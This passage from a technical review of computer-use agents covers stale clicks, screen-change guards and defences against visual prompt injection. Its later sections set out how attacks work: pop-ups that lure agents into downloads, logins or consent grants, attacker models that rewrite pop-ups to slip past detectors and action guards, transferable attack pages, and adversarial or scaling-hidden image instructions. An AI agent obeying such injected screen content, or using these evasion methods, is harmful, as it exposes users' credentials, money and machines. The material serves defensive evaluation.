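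Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, estimate that 17.4% of an ordinary agent's steps on 100 desktop tasks were stale, meaning that a change on the screen had invalidated the action before it ran. They inferred this from screen changes, so the figure may include many harmless changes. Their own system discards a click when its target has gone, which happened only about three times per 100 tasks.

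### Hybrid Computer Use and its guards

Hybrid Computer Use, the Microsoft Research interface described in the first section, dates from October 2026. Its three channels are programmatic (code and commands), semantic (the accessibility tree) and visual (screenshots, mouse and keyboard). The model chooses a channel at each step, so it can check a value in a screenshot and then press a button through the accessibility tree.

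Wang and colleagues compared it with CUA Driver, Cua's open-source desktop driver, which also supports all three. OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 long professional workflows, and the OSWorld 1.0 tests used 361 everyday tasks. The scores are averages and include partial credit where a task allows it.

| Benchmark and model | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | 68.82% | 72.37% | almost none |
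| OSWorld 1.0, GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% | −55% |
| OSWorld 1.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% | −8% |
| OSWorld 1.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% | −44% |
| OSWorld 1.0, Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% | −13% |

On OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks completed in full was nearly the same, at 32.4% and 31.5%. Gemini's large gain came mainly from tasks where CUA Driver reached the 100-step limit.

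These scores provide little evidence of how well agents handle opaque regions. When Wang and colleagues removed the visual channel, GPT-5.4 scored 66.08% on OSWorld 1.0, about the same as with it. Removing the semantic channel lowered the score to 62.79%. Most of these tasks evidently don't depend on clicking things that appear only in an image.

An action through one of the three channels can also make information from another out of date. For example, an action through the tree may open a dialog over a point that the model chose from an earlier screenshot. The interface therefore checks each action just before sending it. For an action by reference, it looks for the live element and refuses to act if that element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, even if one with a similar name is nearby.

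Before a click by coordinates, a layout guard compares the current desktop with the one in the last screenshot. It checks the desktop's bounds, the visible top-level windows, their stacking order, the active window and the window layout at the target point. If any of these has changed, the guard blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. In one recorded task in a word processor, the guard blocked a set of actions, and the model chose new coordinates and continued.

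### What the layout guard misses in an opaque region

In the payment example, the dialog opens on the guest. On the local machine, the RDP client is still the active window, with the same size, position and surrounding windows. A guard running there would detect no change and let the click through.

| What opens over the target | What changes in the local window record | The guard's likely response |
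|---|---|---|
| A local dialog in front of the client | A new window, and a new stacking order | Blocks the click |
| A remote program's dialog in RemoteApp mode | A new local window, after a short delay | Blocks the click if the window has arrived |
| A dialog inside a full remote desktop | Nothing | Sends the click |
| A dialog painted on a web canvas or in a game | Nothing | Sends the click |

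Running the guard on the guest would solve the remote desktop case, because the dialog is an ordinary window there. That requires either permission to install software on the guest or one of the cloud desktops that already include such tools. It wouldn't help with a dialog drawn on a canvas or in a game.

### Comparing a crop just before the click

An agent can instead take a second screenshot just before clicking and compare a small crop around the target with the same area of the first screenshot. If the two differ too much, it discards the click and decides again from the new picture.

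*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* compares two crops of 160 by 160 pixels, each about 1.2% of a 1920 by 1080 screen. It scores their structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and stops if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes such as pointer movement scored above 0.97. When an attacker's window covered the button, the score averaged 0.54 but reached 0.89 in some trials, only 0.03 below the threshold.

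The check produced no false stops in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. All the trials ran on one quiet Ubuntu desktop. A remote connection that sends a rough picture first and then sharpens it could change the crop when nothing on the guest has changed, so the threshold needs to be set again for each kind of connection.

A small crop can also miss a change that matters. Suppose each row of an invoice list has an identical "Delete" button, with the supplier's name 400 pixels to its left. If a new invoice arrives and every row moves down by one, the crop around "Delete" looks the same, and the click deletes the wrong invoice. A larger crop would include the name, but also more things that can change without affecting the click.

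| Area compared | Changes it can miss | Harmless changes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A small square around the click | A different name or amount in the same row | A blinking text cursor |
| The whole row or dialog | A switch to another account at the top of the screen | A progress indicator or countdown |
| The whole opaque region | Changes with no visible effect | A clock, an advert or live data |

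Comparing pixels cannot reveal the changes in the second column of the last row. In 45 trials, the attacker placed a transparent element over a checkout button after the screenshot. The two crops were practically identical, so the check did not detect the overlay.

False stops become a serious problem on busy screens. Su and colleagues reimplemented the check, which also compares the rest of the screen, and tested it on 49 web tasks with moving content. A large model completed 33.3% of the tasks with the check and 39.5% without it, and a smaller model also did slightly worse with it. Results varied by several points between runs, but the losses were mostly on live dashboards and brief notifications, where the check can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters.

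Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a small model to answer fixed questions about the screen, such as whether the target is still there and uncovered. In a colour-matching game, an agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square. With NightWatch, the large model's success rate rose to 44.2%. The target had changed in 3.6% of clicks with this check and in 15.9% without it.

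The screen can still change after the check. In the timeline above, a screenshot taken at 5.33 seconds shows the guest as it was at 5.25, and the click arrives at 5.41. The check would miss a dialog that opens in those 0.16 seconds. NightWatch's check takes about 0.25 seconds, which would lengthen the gap to roughly 0.4 seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) found that stale clicks were a widespread weakness in ten open-source browser agents, and it also proposes a check just before each action. It suggests that browsers could eventually perform the check and the click as a single operation, but a browser can do this only for its own page, not for a guest whose picture it displays.

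Comparing a small crop is a reasonable compromise for a routine click, because the agent can usually undo a mistake. Before a payment or deletion, the agent should compare the whole row or dialog and read the name and amount again. The harness also needs to limit repeated attempts, because an agent facing a region that refreshes every second could otherwise keep discarding its clicks and never act.

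### Confirming that an action worked

The instructions supplied with Hybrid Computer Use include the sentence "Accepted input is not evidence." A successful call to a mouse tool shows only that the local software took the click. The VNC protocol has no message for the server to confirm that a program on the guest responded. Structured interfaces have this weakness too. On Linux, the accessibility interface can report that it invoked a button's action, but that doesn't show that the intended change happened.

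An agent that can't read an application's state has to compare the screen before and after each action, and models often get this wrong. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 tasks failed by an agent that judges, in a separate step, whether each action succeeded. Wrong judgments caused 61 of the failures. In 43 of these, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Some changes are very small, such as a text cursor moving after a click.

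The solution separates describing a change from judging it. Ordinary image-processing software finds the pixels that differ and draws numbered boxes around them. The model then describes the change in each box and sets aside irrelevant ones, such as a clock. It is told where the click landed but not what the click was meant to do, so it is less likely to report the intended result when it didn't happen. After that, it is told the intended action and judges whether the change matches. This made the judgments more accurate and raised task success by an average of 5.94 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.95 on another, but tasks took roughly 15% longer.

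The second screenshot also has to be well timed. The official agent scripts for OSWorld wait from 0 to 10 seconds after an action, according to Su and colleagues. An agent that looks too early may see a half-loaded page and conclude that the click failed, while one that looks too late may miss a brief message such as "Payment sent". A still picture doesn't prove that the program has finished, because pages often pause while loading. NightWatch was trained on recordings that show whether a still screen later changed again, and it reduced the share of steps where the agent looked too early from 9.6% to 2.6%.

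When the screen looks unchanged after a click, the click may have missed, the program may be slow, or the effect may be somewhere the agent can't see. Clicking again is harmless if the button opens a help page, but it would undo a first click on a checkbox, and clicking "Pay" again may make a second payment. Wang and colleagues' tool distinguishes input that was definitely not sent from input whose effect is unknown. In the second case, it tells the agent to inspect the screen before retrying.

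Tactile, the tool layer by Liu and colleagues, does not treat a step as confirmed when the evidence that it worked is weak, and it records that evidence as weak. It also divides risky actions into finding the target, drafting the content, verifying it and submitting it. In a remote accounting program, for example, an agent could enter a payment, close and reopen the draft to check the amount, and only then submit it and look for it in the bank's records.

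### Video and missed frames

According to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026), most agents take one screenshot per step, every 3 to 5 seconds. An agent that takes one every 4 seconds will miss a notification that stays visible for 2 seconds half the time. Keeping old screenshots doesn't help, because none of them were taken while the missed notification was visible.

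Li and Shi's system samples the screen about three times a second and skips a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. It passes up to five frames to the model at each step, along with a transcript of any speech. The model also writes a short description of what is new, and this description stays in its context after the images are gone. In one test, a page rotated through five customer reviews, and the agent had to count those containing the word "excellent". No screenshot showed more than one full review, but the agent combined its descriptions and answered correctly after three steps.

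The system raised success on 100 tasks with moving or spoken content by up to 48 percentage points. How it chose the frames made little difference, and most of the benefit from images came from the written descriptions. But the system also gave the model a list of the page's elements, which an opaque region would not supply. When Su and colleagues tested it without that list, on tasks that needed no sound, a large model completed 37.4% with the system and 39.5% with ordinary screenshots. The extra frames may therefore help much less when the agent has only the picture.

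With a recorded video, an agent can often avoid the problem by pausing, taking a screenshot and moving forward a few seconds at a time. It can't do this with a live call.

### Protected video and windows that captures leave out

Streaming services often protect films with digital rights management. The operating system may then leave the film out of screenshots, so the agent gets a black rectangle where a person sees the picture. Capturing the HDMI output may not help, because that signal can be protected too.

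A black rectangle could also be a dark scene or a video that hasn't loaded. If the player's clock is advancing and the area stays completely black for a minute, the video is probably protected. Subtitles sometimes remain readable because the player draws them separately. If the agent can't read any subtitles, it should tell the user that it can't see the video rather than guess the content from the title.

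A Windows program can similarly protect its own window by making it appear black in captures or leaving it out entirely. If the window is left out, the agent sees whatever is behind it, but a click at that point still goes to the window in front. Comparing crops would find no difference, because neither screenshot contains the window. The system's window list does contain it, so the layout guard could still detect it.

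### Games that don't wait

In a fast game, an agent can understand the picture correctly and still lose because it acts too late. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) describes agents that work out the right action after a 600-millisecond window has closed. Preparing responses in advance helped only when the correct ones could be listed beforehand.

Many benchmarks remove this difficulty by pausing the game while the model chooses an action. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) can run games with or without these pauses. In the paused mode, the game runs for 80 to 800 milliseconds, the agent receives three to six frames from that period, and the game stops until the agent acts. This tests whether an agent can interpret movement, but not whether it can keep up with a running game.

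Zhao and colleagues measured how much a running clock hurts agents' performance on AFK-Bench, a set of 120 browser games. They compared two harnesses using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. VISTA sends at most one action per model call. AutoPILOT also lets the model write a list of actions, or a short program that reads the screen and presses keys about every 0.4 seconds without calling the model again. In a space shooter, one program found the ship by its blue pixels, moved away from nearby red and magenta bullets, and kept firing. It won the game after the agent had lost three times.

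With the clock running, AutoPILOT won 68.6% of games and VISTA 38.3%. In games where an idle player soon loses, the rates were 62.5% and 16.7%. However, both harnesses could restart after a loss, and AutoPILOT won only 11.7% of these games without a restart. That figure is more relevant to software where a first mistake counts, such as a payment form.

On *GameWorld* (2026), another set of browser games, VISTA's success fell from 84.1% with the clock paused to 42.9% in real time, while AutoPILOT's fell from 82.9% to 80.0%. *GameWorld* also has its own real-time version but warns against comparing those scores directly with its paused ones, because the game keeps running while the model thinks.

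### ARC-AGI-3 and what the agents saw

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing changes between the agent's actions, so the games don't test speed. The score rewards completing levels in as few actions as first-time human players.

Current models score at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores can depend heavily on the harness, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

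A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself show that a model can play from pixels. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness may present the grid as an image, symbols or a summary of objects. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *VISTA* that the official implementation uses text grids, so the leaderboard scores probably come from structured state.

Han and colleagues gave their agents images instead. The agents could look back at any earlier frame, enlarge part of it and request exact pixel colours. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100.00 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00, or 94.10 without the colour tool. Replacing the images with text grids made little difference to the score but used far more of the model's context. But these images were sharp enlargements of a small grid, so they were much easier to read than a compressed remote desktop.

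| Benchmark | System | What the agent saw | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard | GPT-6.2 | Probably text grids | Turn-based | 100.00% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | VISTA with Claude Opus 5.0 | Images and pixel colours | Turn-based | 100.00% |
| AFK-Bench | AutoPILOT with GPT-6.1 Sol | Images, plus notices of some game events | Paused | 73.1% |
| AFK-Bench | AutoPILOT with GPT-6.1 Sol | The same | Real time | 68.6% |
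| AFK-Bench | VISTA with GPT-6.1 Sol | Images, plus notices of some game events | Real time | 38.3% |
| GameWorld | AutoPILOT with GPT-6.1 Sol | Images, plus notices of some game events | Real time | 80.0% |

Other real-time results come from agents that don't use the screen. Zhao and colleagues note that the agents in *The World Won't Wait* read the game's state as text, so the scores don't measure how well agents read a moving picture.

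A program that plays between model calls can act after the screen has changed, as with a stale click. An AutoPILOT program can run for up to 120 seconds. The harness stops it if most of the screen changes and then stays still, and alerts the model when the game is waiting for a choice, such as in a shop. But it detects those choices from the game's internal state, which an opaque game wouldn't expose. A small box offering extra lives for sale might not change enough of the screen to stop the program, which could then accept the purchase by pressing a key meant to fire. An agent playing a game with real payments should use an account with no stored card, or let its programs press only keys that can't confirm anything.

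## How defences that see only screenshots perform under attack

An agent can't run the tests for drawn dialogs on everything on the screen, so developers have built defences that run automatically at every step. Several can work without page structure. They stop most attacks that openly tell the agent to do something harmful, but they do much worse against an ordinary-looking request from an attacker who knows how the defence works.

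### Detecting malicious content

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that inspects only the screenshot, before the agent acts on it. The detector raises an alarm if the picture is unusually plain or if its text contains a suspicious phrase.

To measure plainness, SnapGuard calculates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and takes the variance of the results:

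```
score = average of (change × change) − (average change) × (average change)
```

SnapGuard raises an alarm when a page scores below 4,450. Du and colleagues observed that injected content tends to make a page smoother, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless images would fall below it. Suppose brightness changes by 200 at the 5% of pixels along the edges of letters and boxes, and nowhere else. The average change is 10, so the score is 2,000 − 100 = 1,900, which triggers an alarm. If edges cover 15% of the pixels, the score is 6,000 − 900 = 5,100, and the page passes. SnapGuard could therefore flag a genuine sign-in window on a plain background and miss a fake one surrounded by photographs.

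For the second check, SnapGuard runs OCR on the original screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted to make faint text easier to read. It then searches the text for requests to click something, enter a password, follow a link or ignore earlier instructions.

On eight sets of fixed attacks, SnapGuard detected 66% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. It took 1.81 seconds per image and needed no graphics card. Adding random noise to the images had little effect on its performance. But remote desktop compression tends to smooth images, which could push harmless ones below SnapGuard's threshold and cause false alarms.

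*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, to label the content an agent receives as malicious or benign. The models take the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML as input, so WARD isn't purely a screenshot defence. On a canvas or a remote desktop, the HTML would contain nothing useful, leaving WARD with only the task and the screenshot.

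WARD's training had three stages. The first used 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless, so that the models would learn to let ordinary notices through. The second added attacks aimed at the detector, such as instructions to ignore suspicious content. In the third, an attacker model used the detector's explanations to rewrite attacks, and Cao and colleagues retrained WARD on the ones it missed.

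In the WARD paper's tests, WARD caught every attack in four outside benchmarks and raised false alarms on about 0.25% of 7,605 steps in ordinary web tasks. When an attacker model had ten attempts at each example, it got past the fully trained detectors in at most 5.62% of cases.

### Checking the proposed action

An action guard examines what the agent is about to do. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built one called DeAction, which receives the user's task, a written summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action. A language model first makes a quick check and approves any action that is plainly a necessary step, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. Other actions go through a longer analysis:

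1. Look for instructions in the screenshot that might have redirected the agent.
2. Work out what the action would do, for example which button a click at (625, 385) would press.
3. Predict the consequences, including any that aren't visible yet.
4. Decide whether the action serves the user's task.

If the action doesn't fit the task, DeAction sends its reasons to the agent, which proposes another action. In the tests, the agent could revise an action up to three times.

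Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on fixed attacks from the RedTeamCUA benchmark, with GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard's model. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model. On ordinary desktop tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, and the other two agents did slightly better.

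Some of DeAction's mistakes came from misreading what a pair of coordinates pointed to. An action guard in an opaque region therefore has the same grounding problem as the agent it checks. DeAction also added an average of 7.2 seconds to each step, which would roughly double the usual gap between screenshot and click, so the harness should wait until the guard has approved a click before comparing screenshots.

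### Changing the agent's prompt

A developer can also add a warning to the agent's prompt, such as an instruction to ignore pop-ups or to reject requests that conflict with the user's task. In-context defence instead adds a few worked examples in which an agent considers whether anything on the screen is suspicious before it chooses an action. Both methods use what the agent already sees and need no extra software. But the agent's own model makes the decision, so nothing blocks the action if the model is fooled.

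In Ning and colleagues' tests, a warning reduced the attack success rate for OpenCUA-72B only from 32% to 24%.

### The AdaptiveVPI benchmark

Developers usually test these defences on attacks that were not designed to get past them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests them against attackers who adapt to the defence. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, appeared in November.

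Each attack page shows a screenshot of a real website, such as Walmart or the BBC, with a pop-up on top. The agent has an ordinary task, such as finding the lowest price for a 55-inch TV. The pop-up has a title, a short text and one button. It asks the agent to prove that it is human, to sign in, or to allow something such as notifications, and there are two versions of each request. The button leads to one of three payloads:

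| Payload | What the button does | What counts as a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Requests a file immediately | The server receives the request |
| Login | Opens the attacker's sign-in page | The agent types anything into the form |
| Authorisation | Opens the attacker's permission page | The server receives the agent's consent |

Zhang and colleagues combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three payloads to make 180 test pages. The screenshot-only agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had up to 12 steps per run. It went through every page three times with each defence, for 540 runs per defence. They also tested the same model on another 180 pages as a browser agent that receives a list of page elements.

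In the adaptive version, the attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision procedure but can't access its weights. The attacker also can't change the user's task, the payload or the button's destination. A second copy of Qwen3-VL-8B rewrites the pop-up or changes the background, tries the page on the defended agent and receives the defence's response. It has up to ten rounds per page and stops when the attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues then test the chosen page in three new runs.

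The benchmark measures three stages of an attack: *diversion*, when the agent reaches the attacker's page; *engagement*, when it clicks or types there; and *compromise*, when it completes the action in the table before any alarm. Download pages have no second page, so the first two measures cover only the 360 login and authorisation runs.

Attempted and completed attacks need to be counted separately because an attack can fail even without a defence. On older attack pages from VPI-Bench, the undefended browser agent tried to follow the malicious instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the attack in only 35.1%. Most of the failures were in attacks that also required the agent to edit or delete a file.

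### Compromise rates before and after adaptation

These are the results for the screenshot-only agent:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| Two other image detectors | 92.0% | 95.9% and 96.9% |
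| Three different warnings in the prompt | 96.5% to 98.7% | 98.7% to 99.3% |

The adaptive attack averaged a compromise rate of 91.87% across the ten defences. With some defences, the rate was higher than the 92.0% for an undefended agent, probably because the rewritten pop-ups were also more persuasive to the agent. The increases in the table therefore don't come only from evading the defences.

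SnapGuard's low rate against the fixed attack came almost entirely from its plainness check. The attacker's sign-in and permission pages had little on them, so SnapGuard raised an alarm as soon as they appeared. The agent reached them in 76.7% of runs but never interacted with one. All the compromises were downloads, so the agent requested the file in about 73% of download runs. Against the adaptive attack, the agent interacted with the attacker's page in 83.3% of runs. In one example with the browser agent, a busier background got a plain page past the check.

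DeAction blocked many clicks on requests to allow notifications or install a browser extension because the requests were unrelated to the user's task. The attacker's model then presented the request as a step in that task. A guard that checks whether an action fits the task is vulnerable to this because many genuine tasks require signing in or accepting something first.

In-context examples worked best against attacks that resembled one of them. The examples showed an agent refusing to enter a password, and even after adaptation the compromise rate was 46.7% on login pages, compared with 69.8% overall.

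WARD made almost no difference on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, where the pop-ups look like routine notices, even though the attacker had not yet adapted anything. On 52 of VPI-Bench's download pages, where the pop-ups state the harmful request openly, both versions of WARD reduced the compromise rate from 82.7% to 0%. High scores on older benchmarks may therefore show only that a detector recognises openly malicious text.

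Attack pages also worked on models the attacker had never tried. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and showed them to two other open models with the same defences. The average compromise rates were 92.2% for Gemma-4-12B-it and 83.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. An attacker could therefore prepare a page on a free model and use it against an agent that runs on another.

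### Why a picture can't reveal where a button leads

A screenshot shows a button's label but not its destination, which is in the webpage's HTML. Two pages can both display "Your session has expired" above a "Sign in" button, with one button leading to the real site and the other to the attacker's. If the screenshots are identical, a detector that receives only the screenshot must classify both pages the same way. However good its image model is, it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm on the genuine page.

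An action guard that sees only the screenshot has the same difficulty, because it has to predict where the click will lead. DeAction can judge whether signing in fits the task, but it can't determine who would receive the password.

A detector with access to the HTML may still use it poorly. The 2-billion-parameter version of WARD allowed the browser agent to be compromised in 87.0% of runs on the fixed pages.

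On an ordinary page, the harness can read a link's address before the click and compare it with the sites that the task requires. A canvas has no link to read, because the page's code determines what a click does. The harness can still check the browser's record of the page's origin after the click, before the agent types anything. This check would stop the login attack if the address was unfamiliar, but a download starts with the first click, so the harness has to block unexpected downloads separately. In a remote desktop without a relay, the harness can't check the origin.

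### What the study leaves open

The agents in AdaptiveVPI ran on small open models, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. DeAction, the guard designed by Ning and colleagues, also ran on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of GPT-5.1. Ning and colleagues found that a weaker model made DeAction's longer analysis noticeably worse, so it would probably have done better with GPT-5.1.

Each pop-up also had only one button, and the website behind it was just a picture, so the agent probably couldn't continue its task by ignoring the pop-up. This may have raised the compromise rates above what they would be on a real site, where an agent could often close the pop-up or use the page around it.

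The login measure counts any text typed into the form, even if it isn't a real password. On the other hand, the attacker had only ten rounds and might do better with more. Zhang and colleagues also ended each run at the first alarm, which favours the defences because the agent had no chance to repeat its mistake.

The attacks were ordinary web pop-ups, not dialogs drawn on a canvas or inside a remote desktop. A defence that sees only screenshots gets the same kind of input in all these cases, so it is probably weak against disguised requests in the other two as well. The exact rates may differ, because compression, scaling and unfamiliar software could make both the attack and the defence less reliable.

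### What a false alarm rate means in practice

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. This cut the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate from 91.5% to 0%. But the detector's false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on harmless pop-ups, and from 0% to 45.6% on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

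Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 pop-ups, of which 10 are malicious, and the detector catches all 10. It also raises an alarm on 38.9% of the other 990:

```
false alarms = 990 × 0.389 ≈ 385
true alarms  = 10
share of alarms that are true = 10 / (10 + 385) ≈ 2.5%
```

Only about one alarm in 40 is about a real attack. The share depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Malicious pop-ups per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
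|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 389 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 385 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 350 | 22% |

An agent that stopped at every alarm would fail many ordinary tasks, and a person asked to confirm each alarm would probably start approving them without looking. If 10 of every 1,000 pop-ups were malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% before half the alarms were true. The original WARD came close to that rate on these pop-ups but missed nearly all the attacks.

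The 0% compromise rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured against the fixed attack, on the kind of page the detector had just been trained on. Zhang and colleagues don't report a new adaptive search against the retrained detector, and an attacker who could query it might well find pages it misses.

DeAction also raised false alarms. On harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, it blocked an action in 5 of 60 runs with the screenshot-only agent and 43 of 60 with the browser agent. Before the retraining, none of the detectors raised an alarm on these pages.

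Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 9% of screenshots, as SnapGuard did in its own tests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 steps is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or about 94%. At WARD's 0.25%, it is about 7%. False alarms would cluster in practice because successive screenshots often show the same page, but a low rate per screenshot can still interrupt most long tasks.

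### Attacks that a person wouldn't see

All the attacks in AdaptiveVPI use text that a person could read, but an attacker can also hide an attack in an image that looks normal.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider an advertiser or seller who controls a single picture on a trusted website. The attacker computes small changes to the picture that steer the agent's model towards a chosen action, such as adding a product to the basket, while the picture still looks like an ordinary advert. The method needs full access to an open model's internals, so it threatens agents built on open models more directly than those built on closed ones.

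OCR would probably find nothing suspicious in such a picture, because it contains no written instruction. SnapGuard caught 53% of one set of older image-altering attacks and 13% of another. Knowing who owns the page doesn't help much either, because the site is genuine and only the advert is hostile.

Image scaling can also hide an attack from a person watching the screen. Agents often shrink a screenshot before passing it to the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the security company Trail of Bits that instructions invisible in a full-size image can become visible when the image is shrunk. A detector should therefore inspect the exact image that the model will receive, after any resizing.

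### Results for frontier models

AdaptiveVPI didn't include any of the strongest models. For those, some evidence comes from system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models.

In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade uses search and reinforcement learning to improve its attacks. It had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

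A separate browser test had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and the agent encountered the attacks in screenshots or page text. Here the safeguard was "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All the figures below are for models with extended thinking turned on:

| Test and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
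|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

These rates are far lower than AdaptiveVPI's, but Anthropic's percentages cover every attempt, while AdaptiveVPI reports how well the best page found by a search worked. The number of scenarios broken is a closer comparison. Opus 5's 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who found that scenario would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 30 tries.

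The probes helped only modestly in the computer-use test, where Opus 4.8 remained vulnerable in more than half the scenarios. Auto mode did much better in the browser test, but the attacks there may not have been adapted to it. In September, Anthropic said that the browser attacks in its latest tests came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7. If the July attacks had the same origin, the 0% result is weak evidence of how auto mode would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

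Anthropic's earlier browser tests used a different attacker, which made 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The tests have changed too much since then for these figures to show a trend.

The September system card also compares models from different laboratories, using a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan collected the attacks and chose ones that had worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest rate of any model tested. The best model from another laboratory, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic turned off its defences specific to prompt injection for this test, while the other models ran as their developers offer them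 to the public, which may include extra safeguards.

Changing the set of attacks more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score, from 2.0% on the July version of this benchmark, which had 28 scenarios, to 4.8% on the September version, which had 37.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that used other tools. The scenarios differ in more than their interface, so these results don't prove that screenshots are harder to defend. Still, a model's overall score isn't a reliable guide to the risk for an agent that works through the screen.

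## Deciding what an agent may do where nothing can be verified

Inside an opaque region, an agent often can't tell a genuine control from a forged one, and automatic defences miss many disguised requests. The actions it is allowed to take there should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could cause. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit form of oversight for each of several kinds of action, including financial transfers, deletions and permission changes. The scheme below does this for opaque regions.

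### Permissions by consequence

| Action | Evidence the agent needs first | Without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | None, if the agent treats the content as untrusted | Proceed |
| Reversible edits | A known way to undo the edit, and a fresh crop that matches the earlier one | Edit a copy or use the app's programming interface, or else ask |
| Entering personal data | The user's consent to share this data with this recipient, and a record from outside the picture of who will receive it | Open the recipient's site at a known address, or else ask before typing |
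| Entering a password | A record from outside the picture of who will receive it | Stop, and let the person sign in by a route they already know |
| Payments | A payee and amount that match a record outside the region, and a person's approval | Pay through the bank's own site, or else stop |
| Granting access | The same request in settings reached by a known path, and a person's approval | Stop and leave the request unanswered |
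| Installing software | A file from the maker's own site with a valid signature, and a person's approval | Ask the machine's administrator to install it |

An agent needs no evidence before reading because reading rarely changes anything. But it can't use what it reads as evidence for the actions in the other rows. If an on-screen notice gives a supplier's new bank account, the agent can report the notice but shouldn't treat it as grounds for paying that account.

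When actions have separate names, software can apply rules like these automatically. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a program that uses each MCP tool's description to identify whether it spends, sends, deletes or reads private data, then applies the user's rule for that type of action. On 100 unfamiliar tools, its label for the main action matched people's 90% of the time. In an opaque region, every click has the same name, so this program couldn't distinguish a payment from a request for help.

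The agent has to infer what an action will do from a picture that may be misleading. What the harness allows should therefore also depend on the worst thing the signed-in account can do. On a public map with no account, a wrong click does little harm. In an accounting program, any click might release a payment if the account is allowed to release one. If the account can only prepare payments, the agent can't release one, however badly it misreads the screen.

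### Controls that don't depend on the picture

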